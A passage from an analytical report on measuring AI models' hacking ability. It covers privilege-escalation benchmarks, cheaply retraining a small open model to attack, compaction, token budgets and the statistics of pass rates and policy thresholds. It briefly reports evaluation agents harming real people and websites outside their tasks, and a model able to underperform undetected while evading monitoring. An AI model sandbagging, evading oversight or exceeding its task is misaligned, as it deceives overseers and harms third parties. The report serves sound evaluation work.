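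Even a vague hint reveals a lot, because it was chosen by someone who knows the answer. A tester with a checklist has to work through every item, most of which lead nowhere, while the agent gets only the item that applies. On the machines that Probst and colleagues class as information disclosure, where a password or key lies somewhere in the user's files, no model succeeded without a hint, even with the five techniques.

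Probst and colleagues argue that an attacker would routinely have the kind of information given in the hints, for example from a scanning script. The earlier experiments with hackingBuddyGPT give some reason to doubt this. Happe and colleagues ran such a script on each machine, had a model turn its output into three lines of attack, and gave the agent 20 rounds for each. With these hints, GPT-4-Turbo solved 5 machines instead of 4, and GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 3 instead of 2. With the hand-written hints, they solved 8 and 6. The two kinds of help are therefore not interchangeable, although better models would probably get more out of a scan.

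The relevant column of the table depends on the threat. For a threshold on fully automated attacks, it is the one without hints, where the two small models never exceeded 17%. For a person who already suspects where the weakness is and wants help exploiting it, the 67% reached with hints is more relevant. Almost any plausible pass mark would fall between these two scores, so the choice of column would determine whether the models reach it.

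Hints can also mislead models. One hint refers to "bad" programs on the machine. Llama 3.1 8B identified the right program but declined to use it because it interpreted "bad" as a warning. Another hint mentions a periodic backup, and every model searched for a file named "backup". Different wording might have turned some of these failures into successes.

### Training a small model for the task

A scaffold only changes how a model's existing abilities are used. In *Post-Training Local LLM Agents for Linux Privilege Escalation with Verifiable Rewards*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) went on to change the model itself. They posted the study in March 2026 and later revised it; the figures here are from the revised version unless stated otherwise. They started from Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and kept the twelve benchmark machines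 for the final test.

To keep the model from learning the benchmark's answers, Normann and colleagues wrote programs that generate training machines in ten families of vulnerability, with random user names, passwords, file locations and other details. They barred the generators from using any value that occurs in the benchmark, such as its passwords and the particular programs its flaws involve. They also withheld one family, the container flaw, from training.

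These controls cover only the new training. The benchmark has been public for years, so the web pages in Qwen3 4B's original training data may have included it or a description of it, which evaluators call contamination. When Happe and colleagues began, they could rule this out by building new machines that were not in any model's training data. Publishing the machines lets anyone repeat the experiment, but it gradually removed that protection. Probst and colleagues reply that contamination would affect all models equally, and that the low scores of small models show that exposure alone does not teach a model to attack. The first point is a good argument about rankings, but it is less useful for a trigger, which compares one model with a fixed threshold.

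Training had two stages. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate transcripts of a much larger open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, breaking into generated machines. It learned most from transcripts in which the larger model found the flaw without being told where to look and wrote out its reasoning at length. Models trained on such transcripts succeeded in 73% of runs on generated machines that the researchers had set aside. The figure was 51% for models trained on transcripts in which the larger model knew the solution and its reasoning was left out.

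In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attacked generated machines itself. An automatic check rewarded it whenever it became administrator, with a small bonus for doing so efficiently. Privilege escalation is both a convenient benchmark and an easy skill to train this way because success is so clear to check.

Each version of the model then attacked each benchmark machine ten times, for 120 runs per version. The main measure was the share of runs that succeeded within 20 rounds. The untrained model scored 40.8%. Supervised training raised this to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning to 93.3%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a far larger model, scored 100%. With a limit of five rounds, the small model scored 78.3% and Opus 66.7%.

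The two training stages took about thirteen hours on four specialised processors, and the computing cost $121 at market prices. This figure excludes collecting transcripts, trial runs and evaluation, so the whole project cost more, but someone repeating it could skip many of the trial runs. The finished model runs on a single consumer graphics card, and its computing costs about a fifth of a cent per successful attack.

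Because each score rests on many runs, the study also offers rare evidence of repeatability. For a later check on the effect of prompts, Normann and colleagues ran the models again with the same instructions on the same machines, this time 240 runs each, and the scores stayed within about three points of the originals. The untrained model scored 42.1%, up from 40.8%, and the fully trained one scored 90.0%, down from 93.3%.

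The untrained model's score was much less stable when the prompt changed, falling from 42.1% to 21.7% when a bare statement of the task replaced the detailed instructions. The fully trained model's score varied by only about three points across three prompts. Training had apparently built into the model what the detailed prompt had supplied. A model without task-specific training is therefore the hardest to measure fairly. This is a problem for developers, who usually have to judge a general model.

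Other settings mattered as much as the prompt. Qwen3 14B, a larger relative of the same model, succeeded in 51.7% of runs when it could reason at length before acting and in 27.5% when it could not. In the March version, DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 65.8% of runs within 20 rounds and in 94.2% within 60. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on one easy machine in three of ten runs, each time because the scaffold had cut off a long output just before the password. Normann and colleagues therefore recommend checking the run records for such accidents before trusting a score.

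The withheld family is the best available evidence on whether the small model had learned anything general, and the two versions of the study differ sharply on it. In the March version, the trained model succeeded on the container machine in nine runs out of ten, and Normann and colleagues suggested that training had brought out knowledge the model already had. In the revised version, which used new training data, it succeeded in two runs out of ten. The eight failures were the only ones on the whole benchmark, and the overall score fell only slightly, from 95.8% to 93.3%.

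Even a yes-or-no outcome needs a careful definition. In one failed run, the agent became administrator inside a container but not on the machine itself, which a looser check might have counted as a success. The revised study uses a marker owned by the machine's administrator to reject claims that the agent cannot back up.

Normann and colleagues point out that their test is also limited because every machine in it was open to attack. The experiment therefore did not measure how often an agent reports a vulnerability that isn't there, or whether it stops at a sensible point on a secure machine. An agent on this benchmark should always keep trying, because there is always a vulnerability to find. On a real network, an agent that did the same could spend days on well-configured machines, and its failed attempts might alert the defenders. Adding a few secure machines would show whether two agents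 with the same score differ in this respect. For a company that wants to use such agents to test its own systems, false reports may matter more than the success rate.

The benchmark is also saturated, meaning that the best models now score too close to the maximum to be usefully compared. Claude Opus 4.7 solved everything, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, succeeded in 119 of 120 runs. A score of 100% would therefore show a developer only that its new model can do what freely available models already do.

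### Triggers for weights that others can retrain

The Vienna experiments show that an open benchmark can make results reproducible. Anyone can build the same machines and apply the same check, and with enough runs in the same set-up they should get nearly the same score. But the score depends on the whole set-up. Within 20 rounds, Qwen3 4B scored anywhere from 22% to 93%, depending on the prompt and on training that changed only a small add-on to its weights, so a policy cannot treat any single figure as the model's score.

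A developer that keeps its weights private can narrow the range by deciding which tools customers get and whether they may train the model further. Once it publishes the weights, it no longer controls either. Suppose a policy required safeguards once a model reached 80% success within 20 rounds on this benchmark. Qwen3 4B, at 41%, would have been cleared for release, and an outsider could then have raised its score above 80% for a few hundred dollars.

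OpenAI faced this problem when it released two open-weight models in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that tests of such models should cover the ways in which a malicious party could feasibly modify them. The company therefore tested whether an adversary could train the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to reach the High threshold in biology or hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that an adversary could train the model to stop refusing, or go further and train it to be better at the dangerous task itself. OpenAI trained the model with the same reinforcement-learning system that it uses for its reasoning models, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even then the model did not reach High in either field.

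This is a much better basis for a decision than the score of the model as released. However, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's researchers briefly tried supervised training and better scaffolds for hacking and found them "minimally effective". In the Vienna experiments, supervised training nearly doubled a score, and better scaffolds with hints multiplied others by eight. The models and tasks were different, so the results do not contradict each other. The most likely explanation is that narrow skills are easier to train than broad ones. Normann and colleagues trained their model on the same families of flaw that make up most of the benchmark, and it did badly on the family they had withheld. A few hours of practice on misconfigured machines will not give a model the much broader abilities that the High threshold describes.

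A privilege-escalation score can therefore mislead a developer of open weights in both directions. Before retraining, it understates how well others will get the model to perform on this task. Retraining on machines that resemble the test machines can then make a small, limited model look as dangerous as a frontier one. A more informative test would retrain the model on some kinds of vulnerability and score it only on others. Normann and colleagues did this with one of twelve machines, which is too few to support a decision but enough to show why the separation matters.

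A model's results can also improve long after its release. Llama 3.1 8B came out in 2024, and Probst and colleagues raised its score from one machine to eight in 2026. Evaluators in 2024 could only have used the scaffolds and training methods they knew. If a later method takes a private model past a threshold, its developer can test it again and restrict access. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies, so it has to leave enough margin below the threshold for methods that nobody has invented yet.

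## How context management, compute and test settings change frontier results

Frontier models' scores also depend on the set-up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety report for a model built for long programming jobs, gives the results of two assessments from November 2025. OpenAI found the model much better at hacking than earlier models. Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for hacking ability, found it about as good as GPT-5, which was three months older, or slightly worse.

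### Two readings of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI trained to work with compaction, so that it could continue a task across several context windows.

Hacking tasks fill a context window quickly because the agent does not know where the flaw is. It has to try many commands, and a network scan, a server log or a list of every file on a machine can run to thousands of lines. Nearly all of this output is useless, but the agent cannot tell in advance which lines will matter. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and the average command returns 4,000, the agent has room for at most fifty commands, and fewer once its own reasoning is included. Compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, lets the agent continue after the window fills. Ten such windows would give it room for several hundred commands, but a summary can omit a detail the agent needs later.

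OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to ten context windows per run and reported large gains on capture-the-flag tasks, on a benchmark of vulnerable web applications and on its cyber range. It published results for GPT-5 as well on four of the range's scenarios. The newer model passed all four and GPT-5 passed none. A pass required at least one success in 16 attempts.

OpenAI named the ability to work across several context windows as a main cause of the improvement. However, the models it compared differ in more than compaction. One of the four scenarios was a simple privilege-escalation exercise, which two earlier models without the special training, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1, had also passed. On that scenario, at least, the gain over GPT-5 probably had another cause.

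Irregular used its own challenges:

| Difficulty | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Irregular had the software needed for compaction but not enough time to experiment with it much, and OpenAI acknowledged that using compaction more fully might have raised the scores.

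The evidence does not show that compaction explains the whole disagreement. The two organisations used different tasks, and Irregular's totals for the two models differ by only three challenges out of 41. Two other outside testers tried compaction and gained little from it. METR, which was checking whether the model could automate AI research or keep itself running without human help, did not find that the model did significantly better with compaction than with METR's usual scaffold. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, switched compaction on for every task set-up in which at least one run had exceeded 100,000 tokens. Performance rose slightly overall but fell in some settings.

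Neither METR nor Apollo was mainly measuring hacking, so compaction may still help a great deal on tasks with long, mostly useless output. Running the same model on the same hacking tasks with compaction on and off would test this.

The disagreement did not affect the model's rating, because OpenAI and Irregular both judged that the model fell short of the High threshold. OpenAI's own result was also more alarming than Irregular's, so it is hard to argue that the company chose the result that suited it. But if the model had been closer to the threshold, the outside test would have been a reason to leave safeguards off. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group seems to have recognized this problem, as it recommended that the company keep making sure outside tests bring out enough of a model's ability.

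### One model, two sets of figures from Irregular

Irregular tested the next model in the series, GPT-5.2-Codex, twice. The results from December 2025 are in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), and those from February 2026 are in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

| Type of challenge | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 79% | 68% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 75% |
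| Evasion of defences | 49% | 52% |

In December, Irregular tested the model only on medium and hard challenges, using OpenAI's API with automatic compaction and up to 1,000 turns per challenge. In February, it tested the model again in its own harness as a baseline for GPT-5.3-Codex. It again used a subset of its challenges, but the system card does not give their difficulty.

A different choice of tasks could explain the whole gap. The February subset would have to have been harder in two of the three categories, because adding Irregular's easy challenges should have raised the scores. In OpenAI's own cyber range, new tasks alone lowered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's pass rate from 82% in the December report to 60% in the February one. OpenAI had added four scenarios, and the model failed all of them, while its results on the eleven original scenarios had not changed.

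The scaffold is a less convincing explanation. A generally weaker scaffold would probably have lowered all three scores, but the evasion score rose. The two set-ups may not have differed much either, since Irregular's scaffold could have called the same interface. Chance could also have contributed. OpenAI does not give the number of runs, but with a few dozen in each category, a difference of 11 points would not be unusual. The published details are not enough to tell how much each cause contributed, and it is safest to treat each of these percentages as uncertain by about ten points.

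That uncertainty affects Irregular's comparison of GPT-5.3-Codex with older models. The new model scored 86% on network attacks, 18 points above its predecessor's February score but only 7 above the December one. Irregular also tested the models under different conditions. It ran the new model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own programming tool, with web search switched on, and the older models in Irregular's own harness. One of those older models, GPT-5.2-Thinking, scored 100% in the same category. The figures therefore do not show that the newer model was better at network attacks.

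Later scores are even harder to compare with these because the set of challenges changed. Irregular reported on 41 challenges in the three categories in November 2025, but by September 2026, in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the set had 22.

### Success against token budget

Evaluators often limit how long an agent may work by setting a token budget, which covers everything the model reads and writes during a run. These budgets can run out sooner than expected because token use grows faster than the number of turns. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) converts turn limits into tokens for SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. A limit of 50 turns came to about 473,000 tokens and a limit of 250 turns to about 16 million, or roughly 34 times as many tokens for five times as many turns. This is probably because the model rereads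 the accumulated record at every turn, so each turn uses more tokens than the one before. Compaction also helps here by shortening the record, so that every later turn uses fewer tokens.

The best measurements of how compute affects hacking results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, compares models released before November 2025 with models released during that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both with some form of compaction. Older models gained a little from the extra budget, and newer ones gained much more. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million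 tokens to 50 million.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for tasks at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

| | Budget of 2.5 million tokens | Budget of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Trend for the most capable models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

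METR's sample policy set its hacking threshold at 50% reliability on tasks that take an expert eight hours. If a policy required 80% reliability on such tasks, the most capable models would fall well below the threshold with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one.

The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI had added longer tasks to this suite since May 2026, when the longest was 12 hours' work. The direction of the effect is much better supported than its size. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a human needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are most like the attacks that policies describe. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed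 it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

#### Where the curve ends

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested whether success levelled off as models used more tokens, using results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Each task had five runs and a limit of 50 million tokens, with compaction beginning when the running record passed 130,000 tokens. All ten models were still improving at the limit. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. The other two seem to have levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 after making little progress and Claude Mythos Preview after completing most of the steps.

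"Still improving" is a fairly low bar, however. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the rate of improvement at the limit as

(success at the limit − success at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2,

which gives the percentage points that a tenfold increase in budget would add if growth continued at the same pace. They counted a curve as still rising if the result was at least one point. With 71 tasks and five runs each, two late successes in 355 runs are enough to meet this standard. Some of the ten models may therefore have been close to their ceiling with this scaffold. The late solutions to whole tasks that AISI reported are stronger evidence that budgets matter.

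If a model's success rate is still rising with compute when the test stops, its score is a lower bound, because a larger budget would probably raise it. AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If success grew by the same amount with every doubling of tokens, the model would reach a pass mark of 20% at about 14 million. Whether it triggered safeguards would then depend on the token budget, which most policies do not mention.

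An attacker could easily afford the larger budget. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while Anthropic's first policy allowed $1,000 per attempt. Testing is expensive mainly because evaluators need many tasks and several runs of each.

Extra compute helps more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the largest budget in common use on SWE-Bench Pro, and the score rose by 0.3 percentage points. Much larger increases also produced almost no gain on a benchmark of medical questions. AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. Hacking is an obvious example, because an agent can usually tell when it has gained administrator access. In the hacking tests, the software also gave the agents feedback on whether they had completed the task.

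Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, so testing both on a small budget can hide much of the progress between them. This complicates the Frontier Model Forum's advice to compare a new model with a reference model. A similar problem may have affected Irregular's comparison of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with GPT-5.

#### Choosing a budget

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI explains that it still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to track progress over time, although it knows that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit also affects the measured pace of progress. For models released over the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

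Irregular proposes choosing the token budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success indicates what a cost-conscious criminal would spend. A government-backed group might accept a much higher cost per success for one important target, so a developer worried about such a group would need to test with much larger budgets.

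How much useful work an agent can do within a token limit also depends on how the agent is built. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI spent two weeks improving the tools, instructions and structure of its hacking agent, and the same model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved agent needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate.

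Many published results do not state the budget. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported scores on the benchmarks they used, most of them outside hacking. Forty-two sources gave no token limit and 57 gave no turn limit. Without these limits, readers cannot tell whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because the evaluator stopped it early.

### Web access, refusals and time for testing

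Attackers can search the web, so an agent without web access has fewer tools than they do. One scenario in OpenAI's cyber range was meant for a model with a browser, because the intended route relies on a vulnerability from 2025 that the model may not know about. OpenAI ran the scenario without a browser. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded anyway, by probing the system directly. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex failed, but they might have succeeded with a search engine.

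Web access can also inflate a score, because solutions to public challenges are often online. OpenAI blocks certain websites and checks the records for cheating in some of its biology tests, and turns browsing off in others.

In 2026 safety became another reason to restrict agents' internet access during tests. AISI had let agents use the internet in a hacking evaluation so they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and in a small number of runs they took action against real people outside the task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. AISI resumed most of its testing around the beginning of October. That month, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations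 after Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use.

These precautions are sensible, but a criminal does not have to take them. They also make scores harder to compare over time. A new model that scores no higher offline than its predecessor did online may still be considerably more capable.

Refusals also lower scores. In discussing biology tests for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI explained that it counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77% on a set of questions about laboratory work, just below the experts' consensus score of 80%, but counting refusals as successes put it above that mark.

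This rule is cautious and works well when refusals are rare. But if a model refuses every question, as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did in one biology test, the rule gives it a perfect score and the test does not measure its ability. It is better to test a version that does not refuse. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) tested the models with their safeguards against hacking disabled, and warned that the results do not reflect what the public versions would do.

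In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex often gave up or asked for hints, despite instructions not to. Irregular restarted those runs and told the agent to continue. Counting them as failures would have lowered the model's score.

Outside testers usually have little time to discover how such settings affect results. METR's whole assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, as long as AISI spent just improving its agent. A developer has months, knows how it trained the model and can ask the people who built the scaffold. Outside tests are valuable because the testers are independent, but a low score may partly reflect how late they received the model.

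### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

A test gives a lower bound on a model's ability. If an agent gains administrator access in a fair test, the model can do that task, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed with that scaffold, budget and set of tools. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do so undetected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring.

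High scores also need checking, because the agent may have found the solution online or used a shortcut that the test's designers left open by accident. An evaluator can check for this by reading the records of the successful runs. But an evaluator can't confirm that a model is unable to do a task, because that would require ruling out every better set-up an attacker might try. The most elaborate set-up isn't always the best, as Apollo's mixed results with compaction show, so it makes sense to try several and use the highest valid score.

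A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when the evaluator has ruled out more of the other explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on The Last Ones before it reached 100 million tokens. That is far better evidence of inability than a failure at 2.5 million tokens, although the model might have got further with another scaffold.

Even a well-supported failure does not show how close a model is to succeeding, because a model that solves no challenges scores zero whether it falls one step short or twenty. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. GPT-5.2-Codex had also solved none. By September, Irregular was reporting an average success rate of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

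## What a pass rate can and cannot tell apart

Even when an evaluator fixes the scaffold, the budget and the tools, a pass rate is only an estimate, because it depends partly on luck. The agent may happen to open the right file in one run and miss it in another, and the evaluator may have happened to pick machines that suit the model. Repeating the test on the same machines evens out the luck between runs, but not the luck in which machines were picked.

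### Chance between runs and the choice of tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much results vary by chance between runs. Three open-weight models were run in two scaffolds on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each set-up, for 60,000 runs in all. Depending on the set-up, the best and worst pass rates from ten identical tests differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words did not remove the variation, because rounding and the sharing of hardware still cause tiny differences. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed the fault.

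These scores vary by only a few points because they are averages over 500 tasks. Chance variation between runs shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so the typical spread of 1.5 points would be nearly 10 points on twelve tasks of the same kind. Results on individual tasks vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, one agent scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five repeats of a coding benchmark in which the overall score hardly changed, although 16 of the 32 test cases each passed in some runs and failed in others.

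The usual way to separate the two kinds of luck comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a large, imaginary pool of similar tasks. With n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the score is

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ K) ÷ n.

The number of runs appears only in the second term. In Miller's worked example, difficulty is spread evenly from tasks the model never solves to tasks it always solves, so the two variances are 1/12 and 1/6. The table applies these figures to small benchmarks. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the true one.

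| Machines | Runs on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 14.4 points |
| 12 | 4 | 10.2 points |
| 12 | 10 | 9.1 points |
| 12 | unlimited | 8.3 points |
| 48 | 1 | 7.2 points |

Testing 48 machines once each gives a better estimate than testing 12 machines any number of times. Evaluators still tend to add runs instead of machines, because reruns need only computing, whereas someone has to spend time building each new machine.

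Whether the choice of tasks should count as error depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar ones. Generalized accuracy has wider error margins, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the driving theory test as a case where only the fixed questions matter, because the examiners publish them and want candidates to know them. A policy trigger needs the wider margin because criminals will attack systems other than the twelve machines in Vienna.

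Even the wider margin assumes that the tasks are a random sample. Happe and Cito picked their machines by hand, so those machines are not a random sample of anyone's network. Error bars also can't account for the differences between practice machines and real targets.

The choice matters a lot for the small model that Normann and colleagues trained, because all eight of its failures in 120 runs came on the same machine. The published intervals treat the 120 runs as independent, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points for the pass rate. For these twelve machines alone, the standard error is about 1 point, because the model succeeded every time on the other eleven. For other machines of the same kind, it is nearly 7 points, because a new set of twelve might include no machine like the one the model failed on, or three of them. The 2.3-point figure is therefore right for neither purpose.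 Both Miller and *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, warn against treating repeated runs of a task as independent evidence.

Even the 1 point is too optimistic. When the researchers repeated the test with 240 runs, the model failed 24 times. If they spread the runs evenly, the difficult machine had 20 runs, so at least four failures came from machines where the model had succeeded every time in the first test. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a success rate of 90%.

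### Ten machines out of twelve

On a benchmark of twelve machines, each machine counts for 8.3 percentage points. If a model is run once on each machine and solves ten, it scores 83%. The textbook margin of error, 1.96 standard errors either way, gives a range of 62% to 104%. For a model that solves all twelve, the same formula gives a margin of zero, even though twelve runs still leave its true pass rate uncertain.

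Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated benchmarks whose true success rates they knew. On small benchmarks it usually gave margins that were much too narrow, and even with 100 questions its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which covers the true rates under which the observed score would not be surprising:

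(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the observed share, n the number of machines and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Ten out of twelve gives an interval of 55% to 95%, and twelve out of twelve gives 76% to 100%. So a score of ten could come from a model that succeeds little more than half the time or from one that hardly ever fails. Evaluators who do publish error bars often make them too small: *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical pipelines are 40 to 60% too low.

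Now suppose a policy says that safeguards follow if the model solves ten or more. If all the machines are equally hard for the model and the runs are independent, the chance that the rule triggers is the chance of at least ten successes in twelve tries:

| True success rate | Chance that the rule triggers |
|---|---|
| 70% | 25% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 90% | 89% |

If the policy is meant to catch models that succeed 80% of the time, it misses 44% of them and also catches a quarter of the models that succeed 70% of the time. An evaluator would need about 200 machines to tell 70% from 80% with a 5% risk of error each way.

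Real machines vary in difficulty, which makes the rule's result more predictable when the set is fixed. A model that always solves eight machines and has a 10% chance on each of the other four averages 70%, but it reaches ten in about 5% of tests instead of 25%. A model that always solves ten machines and has a 40% chance on each of the other two averages 90% and triggers the rule every time. If the evaluator instead drew twelve fresh machines from the same pool for each test, the chances for models averaging 70%, 80% and 90% would return to 25%, 56% and 89%, however much the machines varied. Unequal difficulty therefore moves the luck from the runs to the choice of machines, and repeating the test on the same machines won't reveal it.

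Comparing two models is much easier if both attempt the same tasks. A task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so much of the error from the choice of tasks cancels out. In Wang's example, the models solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If the evaluator runs each problem once and compares only the overall scores, the models have to differ by about 11 percentage points before the difference is convincing. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many runs lowers this to 2 to 4 points. Wang also finds that when the models are similar, random variation between runs usually adds more error than the choice of tasks, so repeating the runs does help a great deal here.

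This supports the Frontier Model Forum's advice to test a new model against a reference model, though small gaps still mean little without such care. For example, two OpenAI models scored 87% and 90% on 34 web-application challenges, a difference of about one challenge.

### One success, or success every time

How an evaluator combines repeated attempts can change a result more than any of these errors. OpenAI used three different rules in its hacking tests of GPT-5.3-Codex. The model passed a cyber range scenario if any of 16 attempts succeeded. For capture-the-flag tasks, OpenAI reported pass@12, based on 16 runs. For web-application challenges, it reported pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, based on three runs.

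If a model succeeds in each attempt with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^16, or about 56% at p = 5%. If one success in 16 counts as a pass, a model that fails 19 times out of 20 on each of the range's fifteen scenarios would be expected to pass about eight of them. A stricter rule, which researchers write as pass^k, counts a task as passed only if all k attempts succeed.

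| Success in a single attempt | At least one of 16 | All of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 97% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 3% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |

If a range counts as solved when any of 16 attempts succeeds, a model that succeeds one time in five scores almost the same as one that nearly always succeeds. The stricter rule gives those two models clearly different scores, but it scores a model that succeeds 5% of the time almost the same as one that succeeds 20% of the time.

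Evaluators normally estimate pass@k by asking what would happen if they drew k of their m runs at random. If c of the m runs succeeded, the estimate is

1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. For pass@12 with 16 runs, no successes score 0, a single success scores 0.75 and two score 0.95. One lucky run is therefore worth three-quarters of a task. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, point out that the measure is especially unstable when k is close to the number of runs, as it is here. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, rankings by pass@k took more runs to settle than rankings by average success, and on two of them they often did not settle at all. OpenAI's description is also ambiguous. It speaks of pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", and if that means choosing the best twelve of the sixteen runs,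 a single success would earn the full mark.

The formula for 16 attempts assumes that a second try has the same chance of success as the first, which is true for a given task but not for an average over many tasks. A model can average 5% by having a small chance of solving every task, or by always solving one task in 20 and never solving the rest. In the second case, 16 tries are no better than one. Real agents fall in between. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five tries and 0.5% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times. An evaluator therefore has to measure the effect of retries, because it can't be calculated from the average.

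The right rule for a trigger depends, as with the Vienna scores, on whether a failed attempt would expose the attacker. Someone looking for a flaw in widely used software can install a copy and fail in private, so "at least one of many" is the fair measure. But someone with an ordinary account on a company's server may alert the administrators with every wrong password. OpenAI similarly explains its use of pass@1 on the web challenges by saying that a model that succeeds consistently may evade defences that look for large-scale attempts.

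Most attackers are somewhere between these two. If each failed attempt carries a probability d of being caught, and the attacker keeps going until he succeeds or is caught, his chance of success is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d).

At p = 5%, the attacker's chance of succeeding before he is exposed is 5% if every failure exposes him, 34% if one failure in ten does, and practically certain if none does. The same model could therefore be nearly harmless to a closely watched network but dangerous to one that nobody watches. A developer that reports only one of these measures has in effect assumed a particular kind of attacker, and it would be better to state that assumption in the policy. The simplest remedy is to publish the number of successes and attempts for every task, so that anyone can calculate all three measures.

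### Setting the cut-off

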